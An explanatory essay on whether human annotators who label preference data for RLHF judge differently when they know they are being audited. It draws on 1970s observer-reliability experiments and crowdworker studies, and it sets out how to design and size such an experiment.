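# Do RLHF annotators change their judgments when they know they are audited?

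## How preference labels are collected and checked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly chatbots built on large language models, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. These people are called annotators, raters or labelers, and may be contractors, crowdworkers or recruited members of the public. Each choice they record is a preference label. Developers need tens of thousands of labels and cannot watch every annotator read, so they audit annotators by comparing their judgments with some standard. Annotators often know they are being audited, and this may change how they judge. If it does, the value of the data depends on whether they judge more carefully or merely report what they think the auditor wants.

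### From one comparison to a trained system

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had annotators choose between pairs of summaries. In one post, a bride-to-be writes that shopping for a dress makes her anxious. Her mother left when she was 14, she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and she can hardly get her bridal party together. In summary A, she is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party will get things done. She never mentions the first doubt, so A is inaccurate. Summary B is accurate but covers only her fear of turning into a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law, so it misses most of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it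 is harder to judge than most.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. The language model being trained then wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No annotator judged the answers in that last stage, so the annotators' habits, good or bad, reached the language model through the reward model.

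The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which recent work such as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is a logistic function of the gap between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that fits an observed share p of choices for A:

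r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward gap between the two is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If 70% do, the gap is 0.847, so a check that raises the share preferring A from 60% to 70% more than doubles the gap.

In practice, a single pair rarely gets a hundred votes. The summarization researchers usually collected one label per comparison. For each label, training lowers a penalty equal to −ln of the probability the formula gives the chosen answer. If the labels across many similar pairs split 60 to 40, a score gap of 0.405 minimizes the average penalty, so the model can learn the split even when each pair has only one label.

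### Pairs without a correct answer

A checker can't call an annotator's choice wrong without a right answer, and the wedding pair has none that everyone would accept. Such pairs are common in preference work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that a cautious answer suits a medical question better than casual talk. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats the frequent absence of a true label as a basic difficulty in checking preference data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement may come from an ambiguous prompt or from a difference in values, and a majority vote can then leave the views of some groups under-represented.

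Sometimes the annotator has no settled preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a public set of ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as involving content that gave no basis for a preference, 14 as preferences formed on the spot from whatever stood out at the time, and only four as apparent mistakes in doing the task. Because the study selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't show how common inconsistency is, but they do suggest that a careful person can contradict herself on a repeated question.

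Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a disagreement that repeated questions cannot detect. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies that reading consistently. A checker who shares the first annotator's reading will keep marking the second down, although she is neither careless nor undecided.

### How often annotators agree

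Checks on preference labels are usually summarized by the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a standard, give the same answer. With two options, random guessing produces 50% agreement on average.

In early RLHF work, annotators agreed with one another between 70% and 80% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the rate was 72% on the training data. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. For InstructGPT, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers had screened these annotators partly for agreement with their own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. A separate group, hired without screening, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The comparison was not controlled,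 but it gives no sign that screening for agreement with researchers makes annotators agree more among themselves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already noted that low agreement, even among people with a similar understanding of the task, made quality control harder for Scale AI, which supplied the labels.

Agreement rates in newer studies vary more, mostly because the tasks differ. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement on 300 sampled pairs was close to 80%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, though all had passed both attention checks. The most useful recent figure for designing a check comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which measured how often people agreed with themselves. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68%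 of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but a checker who expects 90% agreement on such pairs is asking for more consistency than these participants showed with their own earlier choices.

Some published figures are much higher, partly because of how they were calculated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But the researchers collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart. If five annotators split three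 to two on the wedding summaries, each with a slight preference, this rule would keep only the three who chose A, and the verdict would look unanimous. The researchers credit their high figure to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering.

### The checks in use

Checks differ in what they compare and in how visible they are to the annotator. A check is overt if the annotator knows it is happening and covert if not, though many fall in between.

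Attention checks test only whether someone is reading. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the example "What is the third word on this page?" and notes that annotators can easily tell such items from real work, so a person may pass them and still do the real work badly. Developers of preference data use subtler versions. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. A request for a school science essay, for example, might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and help with booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. For *Play Favorites* (2025), the researchers deliberately spoiled answers, for instance by reversing the word order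 within sentences. They removed annotators who failed repeatedly and had other people redo their work. Annotators who read any of these items will probably guess that they are checks.

Gold questions are harder to spot because the checker mixes them into ordinary work, having fixed the answers in advance, often with expert help. Annotators commonly know that gold questions exist, especially when pay or continued work depends on them, but not which items they are. Some gold questions are easy to recognize, however. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) compares items that carry an explicit notice with items that look like any other comparison.

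Second labelling means giving the same pair to more than one person. The summarization researchers drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. Shared items need not look different on screen, so this check can stay hidden from annotators unless the developer reports the results to them. The same is true when second labels are used to score each annotator against the majority, and an annotator may first learn of this scoring when the work stops. The company that supplied labels for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, removed the work of annotators whom it judged "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others.

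In expert review, someone with more authority checks finished work. Under the procedure in *Guide to: Quality Audit*, which the data-labelling company Appen wrote for its clients, the client chooses what percentage of finished items to sample, marks each answer correct or incorrect, and receives an accuracy score for every contributor. When the client audits one contributor's answer, the software applies the verdict to everyone who judged that item. On the wedding pair, a client who preferred A would mark three of seven people wrong. Annotators don't see this review happen, but other kinds are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues required a written reason for 28% of choices in the main collection phase, and trained auditors graded samples of these explanations. People who have to explain a choice can guess that someone may read the explanation.

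Annotators are checked most openly during training. For some comparisons, the summarization researchers showed new annotators which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the annotators who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers.

Activity tracking records how a person works and does not compare judgments. A writer profiled in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) had to agree to install monitoring software before starting at Mercor, a company that sells training data, so she knew about the monitoring. How much workers know about its extent is disputed. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in European countries against Scale AI over its platform Outlier, and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.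 The complaints allege up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, as Popular AI reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). At that point no regulator had established wrongdoing.

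### Effort, conformity and selection

A check can change preference data in three ways, illustrated here by 100 hypothetical annotators judging the wedding pair. Half read carefully, and 60% of them choose A. The other half click without reading and split evenly. In total, 55 choose A and 45 choose B.

An effort effect is a change in judgments that happens because raters take more care. Suppose some raters choose between two responses without reading them, while careful raters split 60 to 40. If the careless raters start reading once they learn that their work is checked, and then split as the careful raters do, the overall split becomes 60 to 40.

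In a conformity effect, annotators report what they expect the checker to want. The instructions for the summarization work ranked the "essence" of a post above accuracy, so an annotator who thinks B is better might reasonably guess that the researchers would pick A. If ten of the 40 who favor B report A for that reason, the split moves from 60–40 to 70–30. Whether this damages the data depends on what the developer wanted to collect. The InstructGPT researchers wanted annotators to apply the researchers' written criteria, and learning those criteria was part of the job. The same shift would be an error in the data of Zhang and colleagues, who wanted personal opinions and told annotators, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

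Selection effects can change the share of votes for each response even if no annotator changes their mind. If 60 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, a checker who treats A as correct and removes 20 of those who chose B leaves 60 votes for A and 20 for B. The table also shows the chance that two annotators drawn from a large group with the same split would agree.

| What the check does | A : B | Reward gap | Chance that two annotators agree |
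|---|---|---|---|
| No check, half click without reading | 55 : 45 | 0.201 | 50.5% |
| Effort: everyone reads | 60 : 40 | 0.405 | 52.0% |
| Conformity: ten also switch to A | 70 : 30 | 0.847 | 58.0% |
| Selection: 20 who chose B are gone | 60 : 20 | 1.099 | 62.5% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a real risk. Agreement rises least when annotators start to read the responses and most when the checker discards honest opinions. More effort can even lower agreement. For example, if annotators who clicked without reading had all picked A because it was longer, careful reading would lead some of them to choose B.

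Selection effects in real ratings can be worryingly large. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, although nobody had changed a rating. Removing raters also doesn't reliably improve the resulting model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate.

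Removing careless raters can also produce the same result as getting them to read. If an attention check removes all 50 clickers in the example, 30 votes for A and 20 for B remain, the same 60% as when everyone reads. Researchers cannot tell from the finished dataset which happened, so they have to compare raters' choices with and without the check and count the raters who left.

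## Testing whether raters judge differently when checked

An open audit measures only how annotators judge when they know they are being checked. Suppose they match a standard on 73% of the pairs they know are checks and on 68% of the others, and the known checks make up a tenth of the work. The audit score is 73%, but the dataset as a whole matches the standard on only 68.5% of pairs. To find the gap, the developer has to score some of the other work without the annotators' knowledge and compare the two scores.

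Comparing overt and covert checks is fair only if both cover the same raters, or randomly formed groups, and apply the same standard to equally hard items. If a developer openly audits new recruits but covertly checks veterans, experience alone could explain any difference between them, so the developer can't tell whether the audits had an effect.

Hospitals face the same problem with handwashing. The 2022 update of the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, issued by American infection-control societies, advises against openly observing staff to estimate how often they clean their hands during routine care, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. It also warns that covert observation loses its advantage once staff notice the observer.

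Unlike handwashing, though, annotation is a matter of judgment. The closest experiments on judgment date from the 1970s, when psychologists compared overt and covert checks on observers who coded children's behavior. These experiments bear only indirectly on RLHF because the observers recorded fast-moving events under fixed definitions, whereas an annotator can reread two answers and often has no agreed definition of the better one.

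### Observers who thought nobody could check them

Around 1970, research on behavior therapy depended on observers, often students, who watched a child and wrote down a symbol for each thing the child did, such as crying, hugging or yelling. Researchers trained the observers until their records matched a standard. Some researchers then stopped checking, while others checked by sending a second observer on days that everyone knew about. Either way, the published agreement figures described the whole dataset only if observers were as accurate when they worked alone.

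John Reid tested that assumption in 1970, in *Reliability assessment of observation data*. He first checked observers openly, then let them believe he could no longer check their accuracy, though he kept measuring it. Every observer became less accurate. Taplin and Reid (1973) later reported in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* that accuracy fell by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of covert checks. Reid's observers were fairly inexperienced. The median observer had trained for six hours, and the code had 33 categories.

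Reid and DeMaster tried the same thing in a preschool, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (1972). They trained two students for three weeks, until the pair agreed on at least 80% of entries for three days in a row. Then they told the students that they would now watch different children, so nobody could assess their accuracy. In fact, both students watched the same child during the last three five-minute observations of each day. Their agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and stayed between 23% and 42% for nine more days.

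A drop in agreement that large is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single pair. We also can't tell from agreement between two people which of them got worse. One or both may have stopped paying attention, or both may have kept working carefully but come to interpret the code differently.

### Observers who knew who would check them

Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues designed an experiment that could distinguish some of these explanations. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), two assessors measured the observers' reliability at the same time, each using a different version of the code. According to Wildman's *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements* (1977), the assessors deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently from each other. In the overt phase, the researchers told observers which assessor would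 check them, and the other assessor also checked them, unannounced. In the covert phase, observers didn't know that anyone was checking them.

During overt checks, observers consistently agreed more with the assessor they expected. This was a conformity effect, in which observers shifted their criteria towards that assessor's. Extra care can't explain it, because both assessors scored the same records, and a more careful observer would have no reason to prefer one version of the definitions to the other.

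Effort probably changed as well. Under covert checks, observers agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behavior than the assessors did. They seem to have missed some of it, although a stricter idea of what counts as disruptive would produce the same shortfall. Inexperience is a poor explanation. Taplin and Reid report that these observers had at least three months of training and experience and used a simpler code than Reid's, yet their agreement dropped even more than he had found.

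Later experiments showed two more ways for agreement to rise without better judgment. Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977), in *Observer Reliability as a Function of Circumstances of Assessment*, had three groups of four observers code classroom videotapes for 22 days. Agreement rose considerably when observers knew when they would be checked and by whom. It also rose when no monitor was present to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within the same group rather than across groups. Annotators who work from home have no monitor in the room and can compare answers in a group chat. If they do, a developer who uses agreement to measure the quality of their judgments would overestimate it.

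Wildman's dissertation shows that instructions alone can change what people record. She showed slides to untrained observers, who judged whether a behavior was present, and then told some of them to rate more leniently and others more strictly. Lenient instructions made observers less accurate, while strict instructions did not change their accuracy. When she asked those who had recorded the behavior most often to be strict and those who had recorded it least often to be lenient, the two groups' totals moved closer together, but they did not agree on more individual slides than before. The same could happen if a developer told annotators that they favor long answers too often. The annotators might all start choosing long answers at about the expected rate but still disagree about which long answers should win.

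### What else stopped when training ended

When Reid stopped openly checking observers in 1970, their training and the feedback that came with it had also just ended. Any of these changes could have lowered their accuracy. Taplin and Reid tested whether the size of the drop depended on what observers expected to happen to their work.

The researchers hired 18 students at $1.50 an hour to code a film of mothers and children, one five-minute segment a day. Training lasted four or five days, until a student had matched the standard on at least 70% of entries for two days in a row. The researchers then randomly split the students into three groups of six for seven days of data collection. They told the first group that nobody would check its work, and the second that they would check a random 20% or so of its coding sheets after the study. The third group expected checks only in announced sessions,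 the third and the sixth, when the students wrote "to be checked" at the top of every sheet. The researchers actually scored everyone's work every day.

Average agreement with the standard fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the first day of data collection, with drops in all three groups, and stayed between 57% and 71% on the remaining days. The group with announced checks did significantly better on the days of those checks than on the days before and after, by a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach. The other two groups did not improve on those days, so easier film probably wasn't the reason. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly.

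The group that expected random checks was in nearly the same position as a preference annotator who knows that a client samples a share of finished work. Expecting checks seems to have done little for the group's accuracy, but six people are too few to be sure. Individual observers scored anywhere from 42% to 75% on the first day of data collection. With that much spread, a five-point difference between two groups of six could easily arise by chance, so the experiment couldn't show whether random checks improved accuracy by five points or had no effect.

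It also cannot show how much of the 16-point drop occurred because observers no longer knew they were being checked. During training, an experimenter had stopped the film to explain difficult passages and had given each observer a score at the end of the session, but both kinds of help stopped after training. DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977) tested the effect of losing such help in *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, with observers who worked in pairs. Observers who were told how well they matched both their partner and the standard kept improving, while those who got no feedback declined. The loss of feedback may therefore account for much of the drop after training.

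Members of a third group in the same experiment learned only how often they matched their partner. They came to agree more with each other and less with the standard. Showing annotators how often they agree with their colleagues may therefore raise agreement scores while making the labels worse.

Taplin and Reid also found that observers were less accurate on film segments with more varied behavior (the correlation was −0.52). All observers watched the segments in the same order, so harder segments could have caused part of the decline. Observers trained by the professor who headed the project did worse than those trained by the two graduate students. The researchers wondered whether the professor, who had run the original study, had somehow revealed to observers that a decline was expected.

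The best way to avoid the problem of training is to wait until it ends and then mix announced and secret checks. Beth Wildman did this for a master's thesis in about 1974, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*. After seven hour-long training sessions, 16 students coded six videotapes of nursery-school children in ten-minute blocks. She announced checks for half the blocks and secretly checked the other half, in random order. Agreement was 68.4% in announced blocks and 63.8% in secret ones, a statistically significant gap of 4.6 points. The end of training can't explain the gap, because both kinds of block came after it.

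Wildman's figure is a better guide than Reid's 25 points to how an announcement affects people who are already at work. But she measured observers' agreement with one another, without an independent standard, so the 4.6 points could reflect better observation or closer conformity. The gap seemed larger when she compared observers with their own training partner than with members of other pairs, which hints at conformity, although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

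Two pairs of observers in Reid and DeMaster's second pilot showed a larger difference. They agreed on 57% to 66% of entries on most days when they thought they were unchecked, and on 76% and 72% on the two days with announced checks. Midway through, all four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier experiment and its secret checks. DeMaster, the teaching assistant, noticed that they looked surprised. Agreement that day was close to the level required in training, but it fell again the next day. If annotators behave like these four people, a single announcement at the start of a project will have little lasting effect.

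Agreement doesn't always fall when checks are covert. For *Coding of interactions*, researchers at the University of Oregon gave eight people 150 hours of training, then met them every week to discuss odd cases and give feedback. Their agreement was no lower in covert checks than in overt ones. The sample was too small to rule out a gap of a few points, but a fall like the one in 1970 would have been hard to miss. Skindrud's *Field evaluation of observer bias* is also mildly reassuring. Five of its seven observers knew which families were in therapy, but their reports showed no sign of a large bias from this knowledge, whether the monitoring was overt or covert. That study was also small, and the informed and uninformed observers may have differed from the start.

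These experiments make it likely that people record things differently when they know they are being checked, and *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* makes it unlikely that extra care explains the whole difference. But developers can't apply the size of the effect to preference data. Entries in a coding scheme with dozens of categories rarely match by chance, so agreement can fall very far. When raters choose between two answers, 73% agreement can fall only 23 points before it reaches the level expected from guessing.

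### Direct evidence on RLHF annotators

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied whether RLHF annotators knew they were being audited. Related evidence comes from outside RLHF, such as a crowdwork experiment on announced review and data from Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, which scores raters against its eventual verdicts. Research on preference annotators has mostly been about how to measure or motivate them.

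The nearest match in subject is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions, and that stress or distress could shift which answers annotators prefer. They model each label as depending on the state s of the rater at the time. The share of votes for A that reaches the reward model is then an average over states:

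P(A preferred to B) = Σ (share of labels given in state s) × P(A preferred to B in state s)

Collecting more labels tends to cancel out the effects of annotators' states if those states vary at random around a stable preference. But if conditions push most annotators in the same direction, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. Agreement checks won't detect the problem either, because annotators who have shifted in the same direction still agree with each other.

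Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about strain and do not test raters, but their argument applies equally well to audits. In the wedding summaries example, suppose that 60% of careful annotators choose A when they aren't thinking about checks and 70% do when they are. If half the labels come from each state, the reward model learns a 65–35 split and a reward gap of 0.619, instead of the 0.405 it would learn from annotators who weren't thinking about checks. Nobody could work this out afterwards from an ordinary dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such datasets often have timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of workload, breaks or what a rater had read before.

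Two papers on incentives, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat monitoring as a way to get better labels from preference annotators. Both point out that nobody knows exactly how annotation quality relates to the finished model's performance. Researchers therefore can't determine whether auditing improves labels by training one model on audited labels and another on unaudited ones, then comparing the models. A difference in performance could have many causes, and equal performance would not show that the labels were equally good.

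Published datasets rarely help answer this question, because their makers audit every annotator. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, used a language model to compare each annotator's written explanation with the choice it was meant to justify. Researchers then manually reviewed the annotators with poor explanations and removed some of them. This may well have improved the data, but without an unaudited group for comparison, nobody can tell whether any improvement came from removing annotators or from annotators changing their judgments.

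### Running the test on preference annotators

A developer with a working annotation team can run the missing experiment at modest cost. In the basic version, the developer randomly divides annotators into two groups after training. One group receives a notice that reviewers will compare some of its choices with a standard. The other receives a notice of similar length about something unrelated, such as how to report a technical fault. The developer then runs the same covert checks on both groups.

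Everything else has to stay equal, including pay, feedback and the mix of pairs. The experiments of the 1970s show what can go wrong otherwise. If the audited group also gets scores and corrections, the test can't separate the effect of the audit from the effect of feedback. If team leaders deliver the notices in person, annotators may pick up what the leader expects, as perhaps happened with the professor in Taplin and Reid's experiment, so a written notice is safer. Annotators who share an office or a chat should go into the same group, so that those told about the audit don't tell the others.

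Reid and his colleagues lied to their observers. A developer needn't go that far, and lying to contractors who depend on the income would be hard to defend. It can tell all annotators when they join that it measures quality in various ways and sometimes tests different instructions, then vary only the later notice. This weakens the contrast, because many annotators will assume that somebody is checking regardless of the notice. A null result would therefore mean that the reminder made no difference, but people might still judge differently when they feel sure that nobody is checking.

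To test whether audited annotators are conforming to the reviewer or working harder, the developer can adapt the two-assessor design of *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*. In the audit notice, the developer would tell one group that its reviewer cares most about covering the whole post, and another that its reviewer cares most about accuracy. On the wedding pair, the first reviewer would favor summary A and the second would favor B. If annotators choose A more often in the first group than in the second, they are following the reviewer. If both groups agree with both reviewers more often than the unaudited group does, they are probably reading more carefully.

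Covert checks on preference data are difficult because many pairs have no right answer. Hidden repeats partly solve this problem. The developer shows an annotator the same pair again some days later, with the two answers in the opposite order, and counts how often she picks the same answer. Someone who guesses will be consistent half the time. Swapping the order makes it easy to spot annotators who always click on the left, because they will never be consistent.

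The scale of such a measure takes some getting used to. If an annotator picks her favored answer with probability p on each occasion, and the two occasions are independent, she will be consistent with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 80%, consistency is 68%, the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Raising it to 73% would take a p of about 84%, so a small change in consistency on the repeats can reflect a fairly small change in how firmly people choose. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would also pass every repeat without reading either answer.

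This is one reason to analyze clear and contested pairs separately. Before the experiment, the developer can have about seven other annotators judge each pair, and call it clear if they all agree and contested if they split four to three. The clear pairs should include some that only a careful reader gets right, such as one where a fluent answer has a wrong date in the fourth paragraph, because annotators can't improve on pairs that everyone already gets right. If audits make annotators try harder, their choices on the clear pairs should match the standard more often. Conformity can have the largest effect on contested pairs, where an annotator who is torn has little reason not to side with the reviewer. If choices on contested pairs shift towards the reviewer's while choices on clear pairs stay the same, the audit is probably making annotators agree with the reviewer but doing little else.

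The developer should not dismiss anyone based on the checks until the experiment is over, and should count how many raters leave each group. If being told about the checks makes some raters quit, there will still be a selection effect, so it helps to compare the two groups on their first day or two of work, before many have left.

### How many annotators it takes

Small experiments could find the drops of the early 1970s because the drops were large. A fall from 81% to 65% needs only about 120 independent judgments in each group. For preference annotators, a gap nearer to Wildman's 4.6 points is a more sensible target. Suppose that audited annotators match the standard on 73% of pairs and unaudited ones on 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels needed in each group is

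n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.73 × 0.27 + 0.68 × 0.32] / (0.73 − 0.68)²

which comes to about 1,300. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Because the difference is squared, halving it to two and a half points would roughly quadruple the number of labels.

The formula assumes that labels are independent, but labels from one annotator resemble each other because some people are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two labels from one person are no more alike than two from different people, and 1 if each person's labels are all alike. With m labels per annotator, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each annotator gives 50 labels and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the required number rises from 1,300 to about 4,500.

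| Labels per annotator | Labels needed per group | Annotators needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 90 |
| 200 | 14,300 | 72 |

Extra labels from the same annotators soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.05, the test needs at least about 65 annotators per group, however many labels each one provides. The 0.05 is an assumption, so a developer should estimate the real value from its existing data before fixing the size of the experiment. If the correlation were 0.10, the test would need about 154 annotators per group at 50 labels each.

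These figures apply only to the simplest comparison. Testing whether the audit affects clear pairs more than contested ones requires roughly four times as many independent labels to detect a five-point difference between the two effects. With hidden repeats, each observation requires two judgments.

Many teams are too small for these designs. If a team the size of InstructGPT's were split into two groups of 20, the comparison would miss a five-point effect more than half the time. A team of that size can instead put every annotator through both conditions, as Wildman did, with announced and unannounced blocks in random order. This compares each annotator with herself, so stable differences between people don't affect the result. Forty annotators would need to give only about 31 labels each per condition, provided that the announcement affects them all about equally and that they stop thinking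 about it once an announced block ends.

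## Deciding what to tell annotators about checks

A developer that checks its annotators can say nothing about the checks, announce that someone will review their work, warn them of the consequences of failing, or use trap questions that people recognize as tests. Researchers have tried all of these on crowdworkers and survey respondents. The results apply to RLHF only indirectly, but they are a better guide to wording than the observer experiments because they come from hundreds of people instead of a few students.

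### Announcing a review

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared fourteen ways of motivating workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some relied on social pressure and others on money. The 2,055 workers who completed the study did a content analysis, in which they looked at some material and answered questions about it. Five of each worker's answers counted towards a score.

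The control group averaged 2.08 out of 5. Workers who were told "Your answers will be reviewed for accuracy" scored 0.05 lower, which is no detectable effect. Workers who faced a penalty for disagreeing with other workers scored 0.46 higher than the control group, a gain of about nine percentage points per question. Workers who saw wording based on "Bayesian truth serum", a payment rule under which people also predict how others will answer, scored 0.47 higher. Penalties and rewards for accuracy had smaller, statistically insignificant effects.

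This doesn't prove that announcing a review is useless. If the workers were spread evenly over the fifteen groups, each group had about 137 people. If the five questions are treated as independent, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.26 questions. The researchers could therefore have missed an accuracy gain of about four percentage points, which is close to Wildman's 4.6-point gap between announced and secret checks. The real margin is probably wider, because workers who get one question right tend to get others right too.

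The notice may have failed because it added little to what workers already assumed. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) points out that Mechanical Turk workers need good ratings from employers to get future work. Most people in the control group must therefore have expected someone to look at their answers. For the same reason, a developer who says nothing about checks shouldn't expect annotators to behave as if there were none.

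The notice also gave workers no help with the questions. Scores varied considerably with difficulty, and workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States whatever treatment they received. Some of them may have found the task hard to understand, which a reminder about accuracy can't fix.

The two treatments that worked combined money with a prompt to think about what other workers would answer. Someone who imagines how others would read a question may notice that she has misread it. The threat may also have been easier to believe, since an employer can compare workers' answers automatically but needs an answer key to punish mistakes. But workers could instead have scored higher by guessing the most common answer, without looking at the material any more carefully, because the researchers' answer key came from research assistants who agreed with one another.

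This matters little in content analysis as long as the common answer is correct. But when a pair has no correct answer, as with the wedding summaries, the same penalty would only encourage annotators to conform.

With fourteen treatments, there was also roughly an even chance of at least one significant result even if none of them worked. Chance is unlikely to explain both gains, because they were nearly half a question, but the best of many treatments usually look somewhat more effective than they are. A developer who copied these two should expect a smaller gain.

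### Warning people about the consequences

Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested stronger messages on 1,168 online survey respondents. One group read an "audit" message saying that the researchers checked responses carefully, that simple questions would test whether people were reading, and that the researchers might not be able to use data from anyone who failed them. A second group read nearly the same message with a reminder that their answers were anonymous. A third group read a "commitment" message asking whether they were willing to read carefully and answer as well as they could. The researchers promised a fourth group that they would see how their opinions compared with the nation's. The control group saw no message.

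The researchers measured attention with two trap questions. One appeared to ask which newspaper sections people liked, but the instructions told them to tick only "Classified" and "None of the above".

| Message | Passed the first trap | Passed the second trap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Audit | 66% | 79% |
| Audit with anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Commitment | 46% | 76% |
| Promise of a comparison | 39% | 69% |

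Warnings probably did increase effort, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts. People who saw the plain audit message took longer over the questions and skipped fewer of them, and the commitment message raised pass rates without mentioning tests. But part of the rise in pass rates for the audit messages may come from people watching for traps without reading the rest of the survey any better.

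Clifford and Jerit expected this effort to have a drawback, because people who feel watched may edit their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call socially desirable responding. Seven survey questions on subjects such as voting, race and texting while driving measured it. The control group gave an average of 4.46 socially desirable answers, and none of the messages changed that average significantly.

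However, the average does not show that answers changed in opposite directions in different groups. After the commitment message and the promise of a comparison, the number of socially desirable answers from highly educated people rose by about 0.4. Among the least educated, three of the four messages reduced the number of such answers. Clifford and Jerit could check answers to two of the questions against public records, and found that 34% of people who had not voted in 2010 said they had. Among college graduates who had not voted, the promise of a comparison raised false claims of voting by 31 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but better attention would not easily explain the increase.

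The messages also distorted the relationship between education and voter registration. In the official records, the correlation between the two was 0.15. In the survey it was 0.12 for people who saw no message and between 0.25 and 0.36 for those who saw one.

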